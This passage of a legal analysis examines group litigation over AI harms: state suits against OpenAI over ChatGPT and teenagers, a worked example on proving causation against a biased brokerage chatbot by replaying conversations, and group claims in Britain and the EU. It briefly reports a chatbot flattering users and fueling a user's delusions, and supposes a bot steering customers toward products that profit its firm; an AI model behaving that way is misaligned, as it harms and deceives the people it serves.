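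The social media plaintiffs also had an easier task in one respect, because a jury can examine an endless feed directly. A chatbot's tendency to flatter shows only in its replies, which vary with the user and with chance, so the plaintiffs suing OpenAI will need experts to show that the tendency came from the design. But they do not have to separate the company's design from other users' posts, because OpenAI's own model wrote the replies.

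### When a state sues

State attorneys general can avoid much of this because they sue in the state's name. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states shared lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common, according to Bernard and Hendrix. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. They also object to its collection of children's data, and Iowa has a separate claim about its testing of autonomous agents.

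OpenAI replied that its protections for young users are among the best in the industry and that "no system can be perfect," according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had already sued in June, and its attorney general wants a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Kentucky sued Character Technologies in early 2026.

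A state does not need class certification, so it does not have to show that common questions predominate. In *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics* (2014), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a suit with the state as its only plaintiff is not a "mass action" under federal law, even if the state seeks money for its residents. Under most consumer protection laws, a state seeking penalties also does not have to prove that any particular person believed a false claim or was harmed by it. If a law allows a penalty of $5,000 for each violation, and a court counts each of 40,000 teenagers who received a false safety claim as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, without evidence about any family's medical history. Judges often award much less than the maximum.

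The variation in ChatGPT's replies may even help a state's case. If an expert sends 1,000 realistic messages written as a distressed teenager and 50 of the replies are dangerous, the 5% rate is evidence against a claim that the product is safe. The state does not have to identify the real teenagers who received such replies. The dispute would then be over what OpenAI promised, since a company that admits its system is imperfect has not promised that no reply will be dangerous.

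The eight states are following the consumer protection approach that worked against Meta, which 42 attorneys general sued in 2023. Meta settled with states in August 2026 over its effects on teenagers. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* credits the approach with winning $942 million from the company.

State lawsuits do not by themselves compensate bereaved families. Penalties normally go to the state, and even where consumer law allows refunds, getting a subscription fee back is no substitute for damages for a death. In the 1998 tobacco settlement, companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, but smokers who wanted compensation still had to sue. An attorney general can also settle for reasons that have little to do with the victims, and people in states that do not sue get nothing. Families may still benefit indirectly if a state obtains internal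 documents or a court order that makes the chatbot safer.

### Are coordinated suits good enough?

For families like the Raines, coordinating separate suits is probably better than a class action. Their claims are large enough to attract lawyers who work for a share of the award. They can share experts and documents without handing control of the case to a stranger, and a jury that hears their case will read their child's own conversations. An individual suit can also move fast in an emergency. In April 2026, less than two weeks after suing, a woman won a temporary order keeping her ex-boyfriend's ChatGPT account locked. She said that ChatGPT had fueled his delusions about her (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

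But coordinated suits lack some of the protections of a class action. A judge must review a class settlement for fairness, while a mass settlement is a set of private contracts that usually doesn't need a judge's approval unless a minor is involved. Lead lawyers can therefore negotiate terms that most clients have little power to change. A defendant can also settle its riskiest cases early, as Character.AI did with Garcia, and avoid a public verdict on its design.

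Coordinating separate suits does not help people who have not sued, and it does not extend their deadline to file. Under *American Pipe v. Utah* (1974), filing a federal class action pauses the deadline for the members' individual claims until the judge decides whether to certify the class. California generally allows two years to sue over an injury or death, so an adult whom GPT-4o harmed in April 2025 may have to file by April 2027, although someone who could not have known the cause may get longer. Some families will not find the conversations in time. The Habibs waited three months for information while the Lebanese police examined Mathias' devices.

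The system works worst for people with smaller injuries. A user who spent six weeks in a delusion, lost a job and then recovered might have a claim worth $60,000. A lawyer taking 40% would leave $36,000, and a psychiatrist's report and testimony on what caused the delusion could cost $40,000. Sharing the evidence about GPT-4o's design with 33 other plaintiffs would not reduce the psychiatrist's bill, and neither would an issue class. The user is likely to be paid only if the larger cases produce a settlement grid that requires less medical proof than a trial.

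## Proving that a chatbot steered its users: a worked example

The families suing OpenAI can point to particular replies that they blame for a death. Customers of a chatbot that gives financial advice may have no such reply to point to, because each recommendation can look sensible even if the bot is biased overall. Wilf-Townsend imagines a brokerage whose chatbot recommends investments, some of which earn the firm more than others. The law requires the firm to put its customers' interests ahead of its own. In his example, experts find that the bot recommends the high-profit products much more often than it should. But those products suit some customers, and the bot's answers vary by chance, so it is hard to tell which customers received a recommendation because of the bias.

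Suppose the firm has 100,000 customers. Its chatbot recommended a costlier product to 5,000 of them, and a lawful chatbot would have done so for only 4,000. If each extra recommendation cost a customer $500 in fees, the bias cost customers $500,000. Few customers would sue alone over $500, so they need a class action, and the firm will ask which of the 5,000 have a claim.

### The chance that the bias made the difference

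A plaintiff in a US civil case normally has to prove that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the defendant's wrongdoing. The probability of causation is the chance that the harm would not have happened otherwise. For each of the 5,000 customers, it is the chance that a lawful bot would not have recommended them a costlier product.

It is tempting to divide 1,000 by 5,000 and answer 20%. That assumes that the 4,000 customers who would have received the recommendation from a lawful bot are all among the 5,000 who received it from the real one. They may not be. Experts can measure the totals in this table, but not the four figures inside it:

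| | Lawful bot recommends a costlier product | Lawful bot does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bot recommends a costlier product | ? | ? | 5,000 |
| Real bot does not | ? | ? | 95,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |

The top left figure can be at most 4,000, in which case the bias accounts for 1,000 of the 5,000 recommendations, or 20%. If that figure is zero, the bias accounts for all 5,000, but a lawful bot would have recommended a costlier product to 4,000 other customers who did not get that recommendation. The net excess would therefore still be 1,000.

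The same reasoning works for any pair of rates. Let p1 be the share of customers to whom the real bot recommends a costlier product (5%) and p0 the share for the lawful bot (4%). The bias must account for at least p1 − p0, because the lawful bot's recommendations can overlap with no more than p0 of the real bot's. It can account for at most p1, and also for at most 1 − p0, because it made no difference to anyone who would have received the recommendation anyway. Dividing these limits by p1 gives the range for a customer who did receive one:

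- Lowest probability of causation: max(0, (p1 − p0) / p1)
- Highest probability of causation: min(1, (1 − p0) / p1)

For the brokerage, the lowest value is 0.01 / 0.05, or 20%. The highest is 100%, because 0.96 / 0.05 is more than 1.

Lawyers argue over the lower figure in lawsuits about toxic exposure. Schachtman Law's *Professor Lahav's Radically Misguided Treatment of Chancy Tort Causation* (2024) gives an example in which 100 lung cancers would occur without smoking and 500 occur with it. Smoking accounts for 400 of the 500, so the probability that it caused any one of them is 80%. Whenever an exposure more than doubles the risk, this probability exceeds 50%, which is enough for "more likely than not." *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* notes that courts accept purely statistical evidence in these cases, although they reject it in several other contexts. The brokerage's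 customers would exceed 50% only if the real bot had made more than 8,000 recommendations.

### Why access to both bots does not settle it

Suppose a court gives the customers' expert complete copies of both bots. The expert can then measure p1 and p0 to any precision, but the range stays at 20% to 100% because the copies don't show how the random draws in one bot would have matched those in the other.

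In a simplified version, every customer has the same odds, and the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each. The real bot recommends a costlier product if the number is below 0.05, and the lawful bot does so if it is below 0.04. If the lawful bot had used the same numbers as the real one, four out of five customers who got the recommendation would still have got it, so the probability of causation is 20%. If the lawful bot had drawn fresh numbers, only 4% of these customers would have got it, so the probability is 96%. If the lawful bot had used the same numbers but had been programmed to recommend the product for those between 0.05 and 0.09, none of these customers would have got it, so the probability is 100%. In all three versions, the lawful bot recommends the product to 4% of customers and treats everyone equally well.

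The expert could feed the lawful bot the random number that the firm's server drew, but which recommendation a number produces depends on details unrelated to whether the advice is lawful, such as the order in which the software lists the possible words. Also, once the two bots produce different words, the next random number applies to a different choice in each conversation, so matching the numbers is no longer meaningful.

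The answer therefore depends on a convention about random numbers, and a customer would lose under one and win under another. This problem does not arise when both systems always give the same output for the same input. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a cancer screening program that fell below the standard of care. An expert can run a patient's data through a better program and see whether it finds the cancer.

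### Replaying two customers' conversations

The 20% to 100% range treats all 5,000 customers alike, but the firm has their conversations, which give more information about each customer. Suppose Ruth told the bot that she had $40,000 from the sale of a house and wanted a sensible place to keep it for ten years. Omar asked for a technology fund run by a professional manager, which is one of the costlier products. The bot recommended a costlier product to both. An expert sends each opening message 100 times to the real bot and 100 times to the lawful one, with the same account data each time.

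| Customer | Real bot recommends a costlier product | Lawful bot does | Gap | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 62 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 54 points | 87% to 100% |
| Omar | 91 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 1 point | 1% to 11% |

The formulas are the same as before, but they use each person's own rates instead of the averages. Ruth has a good claim no matter how the random draws would have matched, because a lawful bot would rarely have given her that recommendation. Omar has a poor claim, because a lawful bot would nearly always have given him what he asked for.

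These rates are estimates, since another 100 runs would give slightly different counts. The standard error of a rate is the square root of rate × (1 − rate) / number of runs, and about twice the standard error gives the usual 95% margin. To get the standard error of the gap between two rates, the expert squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root. Ruth's gap is 54 points, give or take 11. Omar's is 1 point, give or take 8, so the test cannot show whether the bias affected his odds. This uncertainty does not change either result. If chance had made both of Ruth's rates look more favorable to her than they were, and the true rates were 52% and 13%, her lowest probability would still be 75%. Omar's highest probability would stay below 20% even if the errors had all gone against him. Ten thousand runs for each bot would reduce the margin on his gap to less than a point.

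Replay would not settle every case. Suppose other customers asked the bot to compare several funds, and that it recommended a costlier one 43% of the time, compared with 28% for the lawful bot. Their range is 35% to 100%, which leaves them as stuck as the group was at the start. The whole customer base might look like this:

| What the customer asked | Customers | Real bot recommends a costlier product | Lawful bot does | Probability of causation |
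|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open question, like Ruth's | 1,500 | 930 | 120 | 87% to 100% |
| For a comparison of funds | 1,000 | 430 | 280 | 35% to 100% |
| For a costlier product, like Omar | 4,000 | 3,640 | 3,600 | 1% to 11% |
| Nothing about investments | 93,500 | 0 | 0 | None received one |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | |

Before the replays, the bias could have accounted for 1,000 to 5,000 recommendations. The replays cut the upper limit to 1,760, the sum of all 930 in the first row, all 430 in the second, and 400 in the third. The third row adds only 400 because the lawful bot would also have recommended a costlier product to the other 3,600 of that row's 4,000 customers.

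Repeating a conversation therefore solves most of the problem of randomness, because it replaces one unpredictable answer with a measurable rate. But Ruth's and Omar's rates still differ because they asked for different things, and running Ruth's message more times would reveal nothing about Omar's rate. A class that tested a few customers and applied the average to everyone would repeat the mistake that the Supreme Court found in *Wal-Mart*.

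It could, however, test all 5,000 customers. At 100 runs per customer on each bot, that means a million short conversations, which a computer can run automatically. Each customer could use their own results in an individual suit, as *Tyson Foods* requires. The questions that need a human decision, such as whether replay is reliable and how the lawful bot should behave, have the same answer for the whole class. The firm could still raise individual issues, since some customers may have ignored the recommendation, but its trading records should show who bought the product.

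### Where replay breaks down

Replay requires the old bot, and the firm may no longer have it. Many companies rent their models from a developer, which may have retired the version that Ruth used. The customers' lawyers would need to ask at the start of the case for an order to preserve that version, probably directed at a developer that is not a defendant. The judge in the UnitedHealth case did not make the company produce its tool's source code, but these customers would have a much stronger reason to ask, because their claim depends on how the bot behaves. If the model is gone, an expert could use a later version, but the firm would fairly object that it might behave differently.

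The account data also has to match. If the bot had a note in March that Ruth was about to retire, and the firm has since updated or deleted it, a replay in December tests a different conversation. Long exchanges are harder to replay, because Ruth's second message responded to the real bot's first reply and may make no sense after a different one. The expert could freeze the conversation just before the recommendation and rerun only the last step. But the lawful bot would then be continuing a discussion that the biased bot had already shaped, which would probably make the gap look too small. Another model could play Ruth instead, but the two sides would argue about how well it imitated her.

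The hardest problem is choosing a lawful version of the bot for comparison. If the bias came from one line in the firm's instructions, such as an order to promote its own funds, the expert can delete that line and keep everything else. If it came from training, for example because the developer rewarded the bot for sales, there may be no unbiased version to use. Experts would have to build one, and could build several. Legal scholars and computer scientists call this model multiplicity, meaning that different models can perform equally well overall but treat the same person differently. Wilf-Townsend distinguishes it from model inconsistency, in which a single model gives the same person different answers on different runs. Replay measures inconsistency but does not help experts choose among several lawful models.

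Suppose three lawful bots would each recommend costlier products to 4,000 customers, but differ in how often they would do so for Ruth:

| Lawful bot | Recommends a costlier product to Ruth | Her lowest probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8% of the time | 87% |
| B | 20% of the time | 68% |
| C | 35% of the time | 44% |

Ruth can prove her claim if the firm's chatbot is compared with A or B, but not if it is compared with C. *Multiple Reasonable Behaviors Cases* (Gilboa 2019) describes the same problem in ordinary negligence suits. When a careful defendant could have acted in more than one way, the usual test of causation can support both the conclusion that the defendant probably caused the injury and the conclusion that the defendant probably did not. Gilboa argues that courts treat this as a failure to prove causation, which can lead to wrong decisions. A judge in the chatbot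 case could ask which bot the firm would have used instead, and an earlier version or one on sale at the time would be good evidence. Letting the firm choose C after the fact would reward it for the uncertainty it created.

Similar problems affect claims about discrimination. Wilf-Townsend describes a video platform whose screening software rejects Black creators' videos about 20% more often than similar videos by others. If it rejects 10% of the others' videos and 12% of theirs, the lowest probability that bias caused one rejection is about 17%. An expert could rerun each video through a fairer program, but two equally fair programs might disagree about it. (The example is loosely based on *Newman v. Google*, which a California judge dismissed because the plaintiffs, after six attempts, had not plausibly alleged that the discrimination had happened to them.)

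### Paying for the excess

Proportional liability does not require identifying the victims. The firm pays $500 for each of the 1,000 excess recommendations, and the 5,000 customers who received the recommendation split the $500,000 equally, getting $100 each before lawyers' fees. If the bias never steered anyone away from a costlier product, the 1,000 who lost money each recover $400 less than they lost, and the other 4,000 each receive $100 they have no claim to.

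The alternatives produce very different totals:

| Rule | Firm pays | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Each customer must show more than 50%, using the group average | $0 | Nobody |
| Each customer must show more than 50%, using replays | $465,000 | The 930 customers like Ruth, $500 each |
| Proportional liability, equal shares | $500,000 | All 5,000, $100 each |
| Proportional liability, shares based on replays | $500,000 | $435 for customers like Ruth, $174 for those who asked for a comparison, $5 for those like Omar |
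| Court presumes causation for everyone | $2,500,000 | All 5,000, $500 each |

In the row with shares based on replays, each customer's share is their lowest probability of causation multiplied by $500. The total is the same as with equal shares, but most of the money goes to the people the bias probably affected. Measuring small gaps would take many more than 100 runs, however. In Omar's group, chance alone would make some customers' gaps look like 5 or 6 points and others' negative. If a court paid for the positive gaps and ignored the negative ones, the group's total would roughly double.

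Proportional liability also suits randomness better than the ordinary rule. Nobody can say whether the bias affected 1,000 people or 1,760, because that depends on how the random draws would have matched, but the net excess is 1,000 however they are matched. But the firm's liability depends entirely on the lawful baseline. If the firm persuades the court that a lawful bot would have made 4,500 recommendations, it pays half as much.

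### Arguments for paying by the group figure

David Rosenberg, a law professor at Harvard, proposed proportional liability for mass exposure cases in 1984, mainly to deter harm. Suppose the firm keeps $300 of each $500 in extra fees as profit. If no customer can show a better than 50% chance of having been steered, the firm pays nothing under the ordinary rule, keeps $300,000, and has no financial reason to stop. If it has to pay $500,000 under proportional liability, it loses $200,000 on the bias.

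The ordinary rule can also make a firm pay too much. If the bot made 8,000 recommendations, the firm would owe nothing on the group average. With one more recommendation, all 8,001 customers could claim in full, for about $4 million, although the excess recommendations would have cost them only half that. In *Probabilistic Tort Law*, Pressman (2026) proposes using partial damages in all injury cases. Many states already allow them when a doctor's negligence worsens the odds of a patient who would probably have died anyway. If the negligence raised the risk of death from 60% to 80%, it accounts for a quarter of the final risk, and the family can recover part of its damages instead of nothing. Applied to every case, partial damages would reduce some awards and create others. Pressman would let judges decide, case by case, whether the odds are too speculative to use. In *Fairness and Uncertainty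 in Torts*, Bregant and Dillof compare such a change to the adoption of comparative fault, which let plaintiffs who were partly to blame recover part of their losses, and think it would arguably be a bigger break with the past.

Rosenberg (2014), in *A Sampling-Based System of Civil Liability*, went further and argued that courts should set a defendant's total damages by sampling. If 100 people sue and two randomly chosen claims are worth $10 and $20, the defendant pays 100 times the average, or $1,500. A sample may be too high or too low, but a company deciding in advance whether to take precautions can expect to pay the right amount on average. Plaintiffs could not opt out, and the money would generally go to a public insurance program such as Social Security rather than to the people who sued. This would deter the brokerage as well as any other rule, but Ruth would get nothing directly.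 Few customers would consider that a remedy, though a legislature could set the total Rosenberg's way and still pay the customers.

Alexandra Lahav, another law professor, calls causation that can only be expressed as a probability "chancy causation." In a 2022 essay she argued that the usual test has no factual answer in such cases, so courts are making a policy decision about who should bear the loss. Schachtman Law disagrees, arguing that the probability is itself a fact to which a court can apply the ordinary standard. It compares the 500 lung cancers to an urn with 100 white balls and 400 red ones, in which any ball drawn has an 80% chance of being red.

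The urn is a fair picture of cancer if smoking never prevents a case, because each ball already has a color even if nobody can see it. It fits the chatbot poorly because a customer whose range is 35% to 100% has no hidden color. The answer for that customer depends on how one imagines the random draws, which no further evidence about the bots can settle, so a court deciding the claim has to choose a rule. Lahav's argument therefore seems stronger for random software than for the diseases she wrote about, but only for customers in the middle. For Ruth and Omar, the evidence settles the answer however one imagines the draws, so the policy question does not arise.

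Supporters of sampling also question how accurate ordinary trials are. According to a summary on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Cheng argues that the outcome of a single trial depends partly on the jury's mood and the lawyers' skill, so the average of several trials may be closer to the truth than any one of them. If juries hearing a $500 claim typically miss by $200 in either direction, the average of 25 similar trials will typically miss by about $40. But averaging works only when the claims are similar, and an average of Ruth's claim and Omar's would be wrong for both, however many juries contributed to it.

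*A Normative Evaluation of Actuarial Litigation* (Bone, 2011) argues that sampling is justified in many more situations than courts recognize, and that limiting it does society serious harm. For example, if courts refuse to use group figures and no replay is possible, the brokerage's 5,000 customers receive nothing. That is further from the $500,000 they lost than the total under any other rule except full payment to everyone.

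### Accuracy for each customer

Equal shares of $100 would make the defendant pay the right total, but they would not give each plaintiff the right amount, which is the usual objection to them. *Personalized Class Actions* (Ben-Shahar 2022) calls these two goals defendant accuracy and plaintiff accuracy. Ben-Shahar finds it mystifying that the Supreme Court cares so much about plaintiff accuracy, since the defendant raises the objection and the plaintiffs usually get nothing when a court upholds it. The *Wal-Mart* majority's reason was the company's right to individual defenses. The brokerage's defenses, however, would all concern whether its bot would have given the same advice anyway, which replay tests.

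Ben-Shahar would answer the objection with a formula that calculates a separate amount for each class member. In a pay discrimination case, it would compare each woman's wage with what the employer typically paid men with the same experience, job and location. It would show that some women lost a lot and others nothing. Replay does the same for the brokerage's customers, with the lawful bot as the benchmark instead of the male employees. Ben-Shahar concedes that a formula is much harder to write when the evidence in each case is not statistical, as in a claim about a carcinogen.

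Salib proposes a different method for such cases. A jury would decide the claims of a random sample of class members, and software would learn from those verdicts to predict what the jury would have decided for everyone else. Salib cites a Canadian program that learned from 600 court decisions to classify workers as employees or contractors. It used 21 facts about each worker and was more than 90% accurate. Salib thinks a few hundred sample verdicts might be enough for many questions.

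In the brokerage case, software like this could help with questions that a jury can answer by reading a conversation, such as whether Ruth wanted the costlier product. It could not show what a lawful bot would have recommended, because the jurors don't know that either, and the software would only learn to copy their guesses. If the 200 sample hearings cost $5,000 each, they would also use up $1 million in a case worth $500,000, while the replays need no hearings.

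At 90% accuracy, about 500 of 5,000 customers would still get wrong results. Salib therefore also offers a weaker version in which either side can challenge a result before a real jury. Tidmarsh, in *Resurrecting Trial by Statistics*, had proposed a similar rule for sampling, in which everyone would presumptively receive the sample average. Salib replies that average awards would attract far more challenges, because many people would be owed much more or much less than the average. That is true when claims are large, but with $500 at stake nobody would pay a lawyer to challenge a result, so in this case either presumption would be final in practice.

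### Due process and the jury

Abramowicz (2025), in *Random Sampling of and in Adjudications*, doubts Salib's prediction that accuracy for each person would satisfy the Supreme Court. On his reading, the justices believe that due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, requires courts to hear evidence about a person before deciding that person's claim. He notes that even the *Wal-Mart* dissenters did not defend deciding claims by statistics, so new appointments to the Court would probably not change the rule.

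If Abramowicz is right, the equal shares of $100 would probably fail, but shares based on replays have a better chance because the expert tests each customer's own message and account data, and the firm can inspect and dispute any result. The jury objection is also weaker than in *Cimino*. A jury in the brokerage case could choose the lawful baseline, decide whether to trust the replays, and set the loss per recommendation, leaving only arithmetic. But the firm could also demand that a jury decide the claims of borderline customers, such as those who asked for a comparison of funds.

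Proportional liability is harder to defend in court, even if the shares are accurate, because it compensates people who have not met the usual standard of proof. Judges have been reluctant to adopt it on their own in mass injury cases. Someone like Omar may also lack the concrete injury that *TransUnion* requires. A legislature could change the standard of proof, or avoid the question by making the use of a biased bot unlawful in itself, but it could not remove the injury requirement in federal court.

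Abramowicz suggests a way around some of these obstacles that needs no new law. Customers could transfer their claims to a partnership or trust, or sign an agreement to share the proceeds. The group would then sue as a single plaintiff and present a random sample of its claims as evidence, as companies already do with surveys. A partnership that owned all 5,000 claims could calculate its total loss without proving which 1,000 were valid, though a judge might still require that proof. The members would agree on how to divide the money, and could use the replays to do so.

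A partnership covers only the customers who sign up, and persuading them to join is difficult. If they joined at the rate that applicants probably did in *Mobley v. Workday*, fewer than 2 in 1,000, the partnership would own at most about ten of the 5,000 claims.

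## Group claims in Britain and the European Union

Group claims about AI have so far been easier to bring in Britain and the European Union than in the United States only when the claimants wanted to stop a practice or when a special statute changed the rules on damages. Courts there have no predominance requirement, and *Wal-Mart* does not bind them, so the limited difference suggests that American procedure is not the main obstacle to such claims.

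### The "same interest" rule in England

England has three procedures for group claims, which the UK Supreme Court compared in *Lloyd v Google LLC* (2021). Under a group litigation order, one judge manages many similar claims, but each person has to sign up. Few people sign up when the sums are small. After an employee of the supermarket chain Morrisons published colleagues' personal data online, fewer than 10,000 of about 100,000 affected workers joined the claim. Price fixing of replica football shirts affected at least 1.2 million people, but only 130 joined an opt-in claim over it.

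Competition law has its own procedure, called collective proceedings, in which one person can sue for everyone who does not opt out. For other claims there is the representative action, a procedure several hundred years old in which one person sues for everyone with "the same interest" in the claim. The result normally binds them even if they never heard of the case, though a judge can let them opt out.

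Richard Lloyd, a former head of the consumer group Which?, tried to use the representative action against Google. Apple's Safari browser normally blocked the cookies that advertisers use to follow people between websites. Lloyd alleged that for several months in 2011 and 2012 Google bypassed this block on iPhones and tracked their owners without consent. A litigation funder financed his claim on behalf of more than four million people, and he suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total.

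The Supreme Court unanimously stopped the claim, but it read "the same interest" broadly. Lord Leggatt wrote that class members can have different circumstances as long as arguing for some of them does not harm the others. Flower importers who accused British Airways of fixing freight prices had failed that test in 2010. Some had paid the airline directly and others had bought from those customers, so each group would have wanted to prove that it had borne the extra cost. The iPhone users had no such conflict, although some used the internet far more than others.

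Lloyd could therefore have asked the court to declare that Google had broken the law and that anyone it harmed was entitled to compensation. Each user would then have made a separate claim for money. As with an American issue class, the first stage produces no money for a litigation funder, and most claims in the second stage cost more to bring than they are worth.

### Why £750 each failed

Lloyd instead asked for the same sum for everyone, arguing that each user had lost control of their data. The court rejected this because the Data Protection Act 1998 allowed compensation for material damage or distress, not for a breach by itself. Leggatt added that the claim would have failed even without that rule, because the right amount for each person would depend on how long Google had tracked them, what it had learned and how it had used the information.

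Lloyd responded by claiming only the minimum harm that every member had suffered. But a person could belong to the class after visiting a single website that carried Google's advertisements. Lloyd did not plan to prove anything more about any member, because further facts would have varied from person to person. All he could show for each member was that Google had put a cookie on their phone, which the court thought too trivial for damages. He also proposed to base damages on what Google would have paid for permission. Leggatt replied that permission to place a cookie, but not to collect anything through it, is worth nothing.

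The same reasoning would apply to a company that secretly sold chatbot conversations. One user might have asked for a pancake recipe and another described an affair. A uniform payment could not exceed what the first user was owed, which might be nothing.

English courts can award everyone in a group the same damages when they all suffered the same loss. Leggatt's examples were a company wrongly charging everyone a fixed fee and a defect reducing a product's value by the same amount for every buyer. A claim like the one against Tesla might qualify, since the buyers paid for the same missing capability.

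Andrew Prismall sued Google and its AI company DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million patients. A London hospital trust had given DeepMind their records for an app that alerted doctors to kidney injuries. Prismall relied on misuse of private information, a wrong for which a court can award damages without proof of distress. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the few facts common to all the patients did not show that each of them had a good claim. The app did not use AI, and the difficulty came from differences among the patients and their records.

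### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, the picture agency, sued Stability AI in London in 2023 over Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. Getty alleged that Stability had trained the model on millions of Getty's pictures and that some outputs copied them. Photographers who license their work exclusively to Getty keep the copyright and can sue too. There were probably more than 50,000 of these photographers. Thomas Barwick was one of them, and his company proposed to represent the rest.

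In January 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith refused to let a representative claim against Stability AI proceed, mainly because of how Getty had defined the class. As McCormick and Patel explain in *RepresentAItive Actions?* (2025), the class consisted of owners who had licensed works exclusively to Getty and whose copyright Stability had infringed. Nobody could know who belonged to it until a trial had decided whether Stability had infringed any copyrights. If Stability won, the class would have no members, so the judgment would not stop the photographers from suing again.

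Getty also described the members as people with exclusive licenses whose works Stability had used for training. The licenses were easy to check, but it was harder to check which works had been used, since Stability admitted only to using "at least some" images from Getty's websites. Smith thought identifying the works would be "wholly disproportionate and practically impossible without significant resources," according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Court breaks up representative action romance*.

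Some records did exist. Stability trained the model on parts of LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion web addresses with captions. But Smith recorded in her later trial judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (High Court of England and Wales, 2025), that Stability argued the images used depended on the filters applied before each training run. The class Judge Alsup certified in *Bartz* avoided both problems, because membership depended on registration dates and a catalog of downloaded files.

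Smith added that she would have used her discretion to refuse the claim even if the rules had allowed it, because the definition was inadequate and neither side had explained how the court would handle the photographers' claims at trial. She also saw no common interest in the claim about outputs. Getty alleged that users could make the model copy a work by typing a description, supplying an image, or both. According to McCormick and Patel, she reasoned that a ruling on typed prompts would help only some photographers, and that a court would have to compare each generated image with the work it had allegedly copied. This part of the refusal did depend on how an AI system behaves, and an American judge would probably have raised the same objection.

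### What the court allowed instead

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Smith suggested letting Getty sue over the licensed works without making the photographers parties, and using sample cases to settle the main issues. Her condition was that Stability must not face a second round of claims from the photographers. Getty had refused to give a guarantee, but gave one after the ruling. Freshfields' *Getty v Stability AI* (2025) reports that Getty promised to cover Stability's damages and legal costs if a photographer sued later, and to take reasonable steps to enforce the contract terms that let it control such claims. The court then gave permission.

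Those contract terms gave Getty much of what Abramowicz's partnership would give the brokerage's customers, and Getty didn't have to recruit anybody. They also made sampling easier. The two sides sorted the license agreements into 14 groups and chose one agreement from each, and Smith's ruling on that agreement would apply to its whole group. This method is far safer than the one in *Hilao* because a standard contract means much the same thing whoever signs it.

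The photographers gained little from the arrangement. Getty dropped its claim over training during the 2025 trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped the copyright claim over outputs, since Stability had blocked the prompts in question. In November 2025, Smith rejected the remaining copyright claim, that the model was itself an infringing copy. Getty took that ruling to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

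Random variation played a larger part in Getty's trademark claim. Stable Diffusion sometimes added versions of Getty's watermarks to its images, ranging from near copies to smudges. Smith asked, for each version of the model, whether at least one real user in Britain had probably generated a watermark. She found that users of the earlier versions had, but found no such evidence for two later ones. Getty could have searched some of the 243 million images that Stability had stored, but decided not to, apparently because of the cost. Smith found only limited infringement.

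Asking whether an output reached "at least one user" is much easier to answer than a question about each member of a class. If people generate millions of images, even a very rare output will almost certainly reach someone. One company owned the watermarks, so a single example could support its claim. If each of 50,000 photographers had to show that the model had copied their own pictures, rare copying would leave most of them without a claim.

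### Merricks v Mastercard and damages for the whole class

Competition claims are an exception to these limits. Walter Merricks, a former chief financial ombudsman, sued Mastercard on behalf of about 46 million people. He argued that card payment fees had raised prices in shops for years, including for customers who paid in cash. People had bought different things in different places, and shops had passed on different shares of the fees, so nobody could have worked out each person's loss.

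The Competition Act 1998 lets the Competition Appeal Tribunal award damages to a class as a whole without assessing what each member lost. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the tribunal need only distribute the money justly, which could mean equal shares. Claims must raise the "same, similar or related issues of fact or law," a broader test than "the same interest," according to CMS's *Google defeats Lloyd's claim*.

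This is close to proportional liability, and it shows that a legislature can remove the problem that defeated Lloyd. The brokerage's customers could not use it, because biased advice is not in itself a breach of competition law. But British tenants could use it if landlords fixed rents through shared software, as tenants alleged in the RealPage litigation.

Class members may each receive little even when an award covers the whole class. Merricks originally claimed about £14 billion, and in 2025 the tribunal approved a settlement of £200 million, or about £4.35 for each of the 46 million people. Those who claim should get more, because most people will not claim.

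### Consumer groups and the AI Act

In the European Union, group claims usually come from an organization rather than a victim. *Directive (EU) 2020/1828*, the Representative Actions Directive, requires every member state to let "qualified entities" sue businesses on behalf of consumers. These are consumer organizations or public bodies that a member state has approved. They can sue without waiting for a regulator to find a violation, and consumers can benefit from a court's award without suing separately.

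The directive covers only breaches of the laws listed in its annex. Article 110 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, added that act to the list. A consumer group could therefore sue a company for not telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, regardless of the answers each person then received.

To win an injunction, the group does not have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company was careless, and consumers do not have to join. Compensation is harder to win, and each country decides whether consumers must opt in or may opt out, although people who live in another country must always opt in. The directive also lets each country decide how similar the claims must be, so two national courts could disagree about whether the users of one chatbot can claim together, much as American appeals courts disagree about classes that include uninjured members.

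Consumers must seek compensation under other laws because the AI Act does not create a right to it. The directive protects only consumers, so job applicants like those in *Mobley v. Workday* would probably need a different procedure, such as a claim by a trade union, unless their country has extended the directive's rules to them.

### Collective cases in Germany and the Netherlands

A German case shows that it is easier to challenge a practice than to claim money for it. A consumer group in North Rhine-Westphalia asked a Cologne court to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of Facebook and Instagram users. In May 2025 the court refused an urgent order because it thought, on a preliminary view, that the training was lawful. The large differences among users' posts did not prevent the group from suing.

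Dutch law goes further than the directive requires. Since 2020 a nonprofit foundation has been able to claim damages for a whole group, and the judgment binds people living in the Netherlands unless they opt out. The court must first decide whether the claim is admissible. The members' interests have to be similar enough to combine, and a collective claim has to be more efficient than individual ones.

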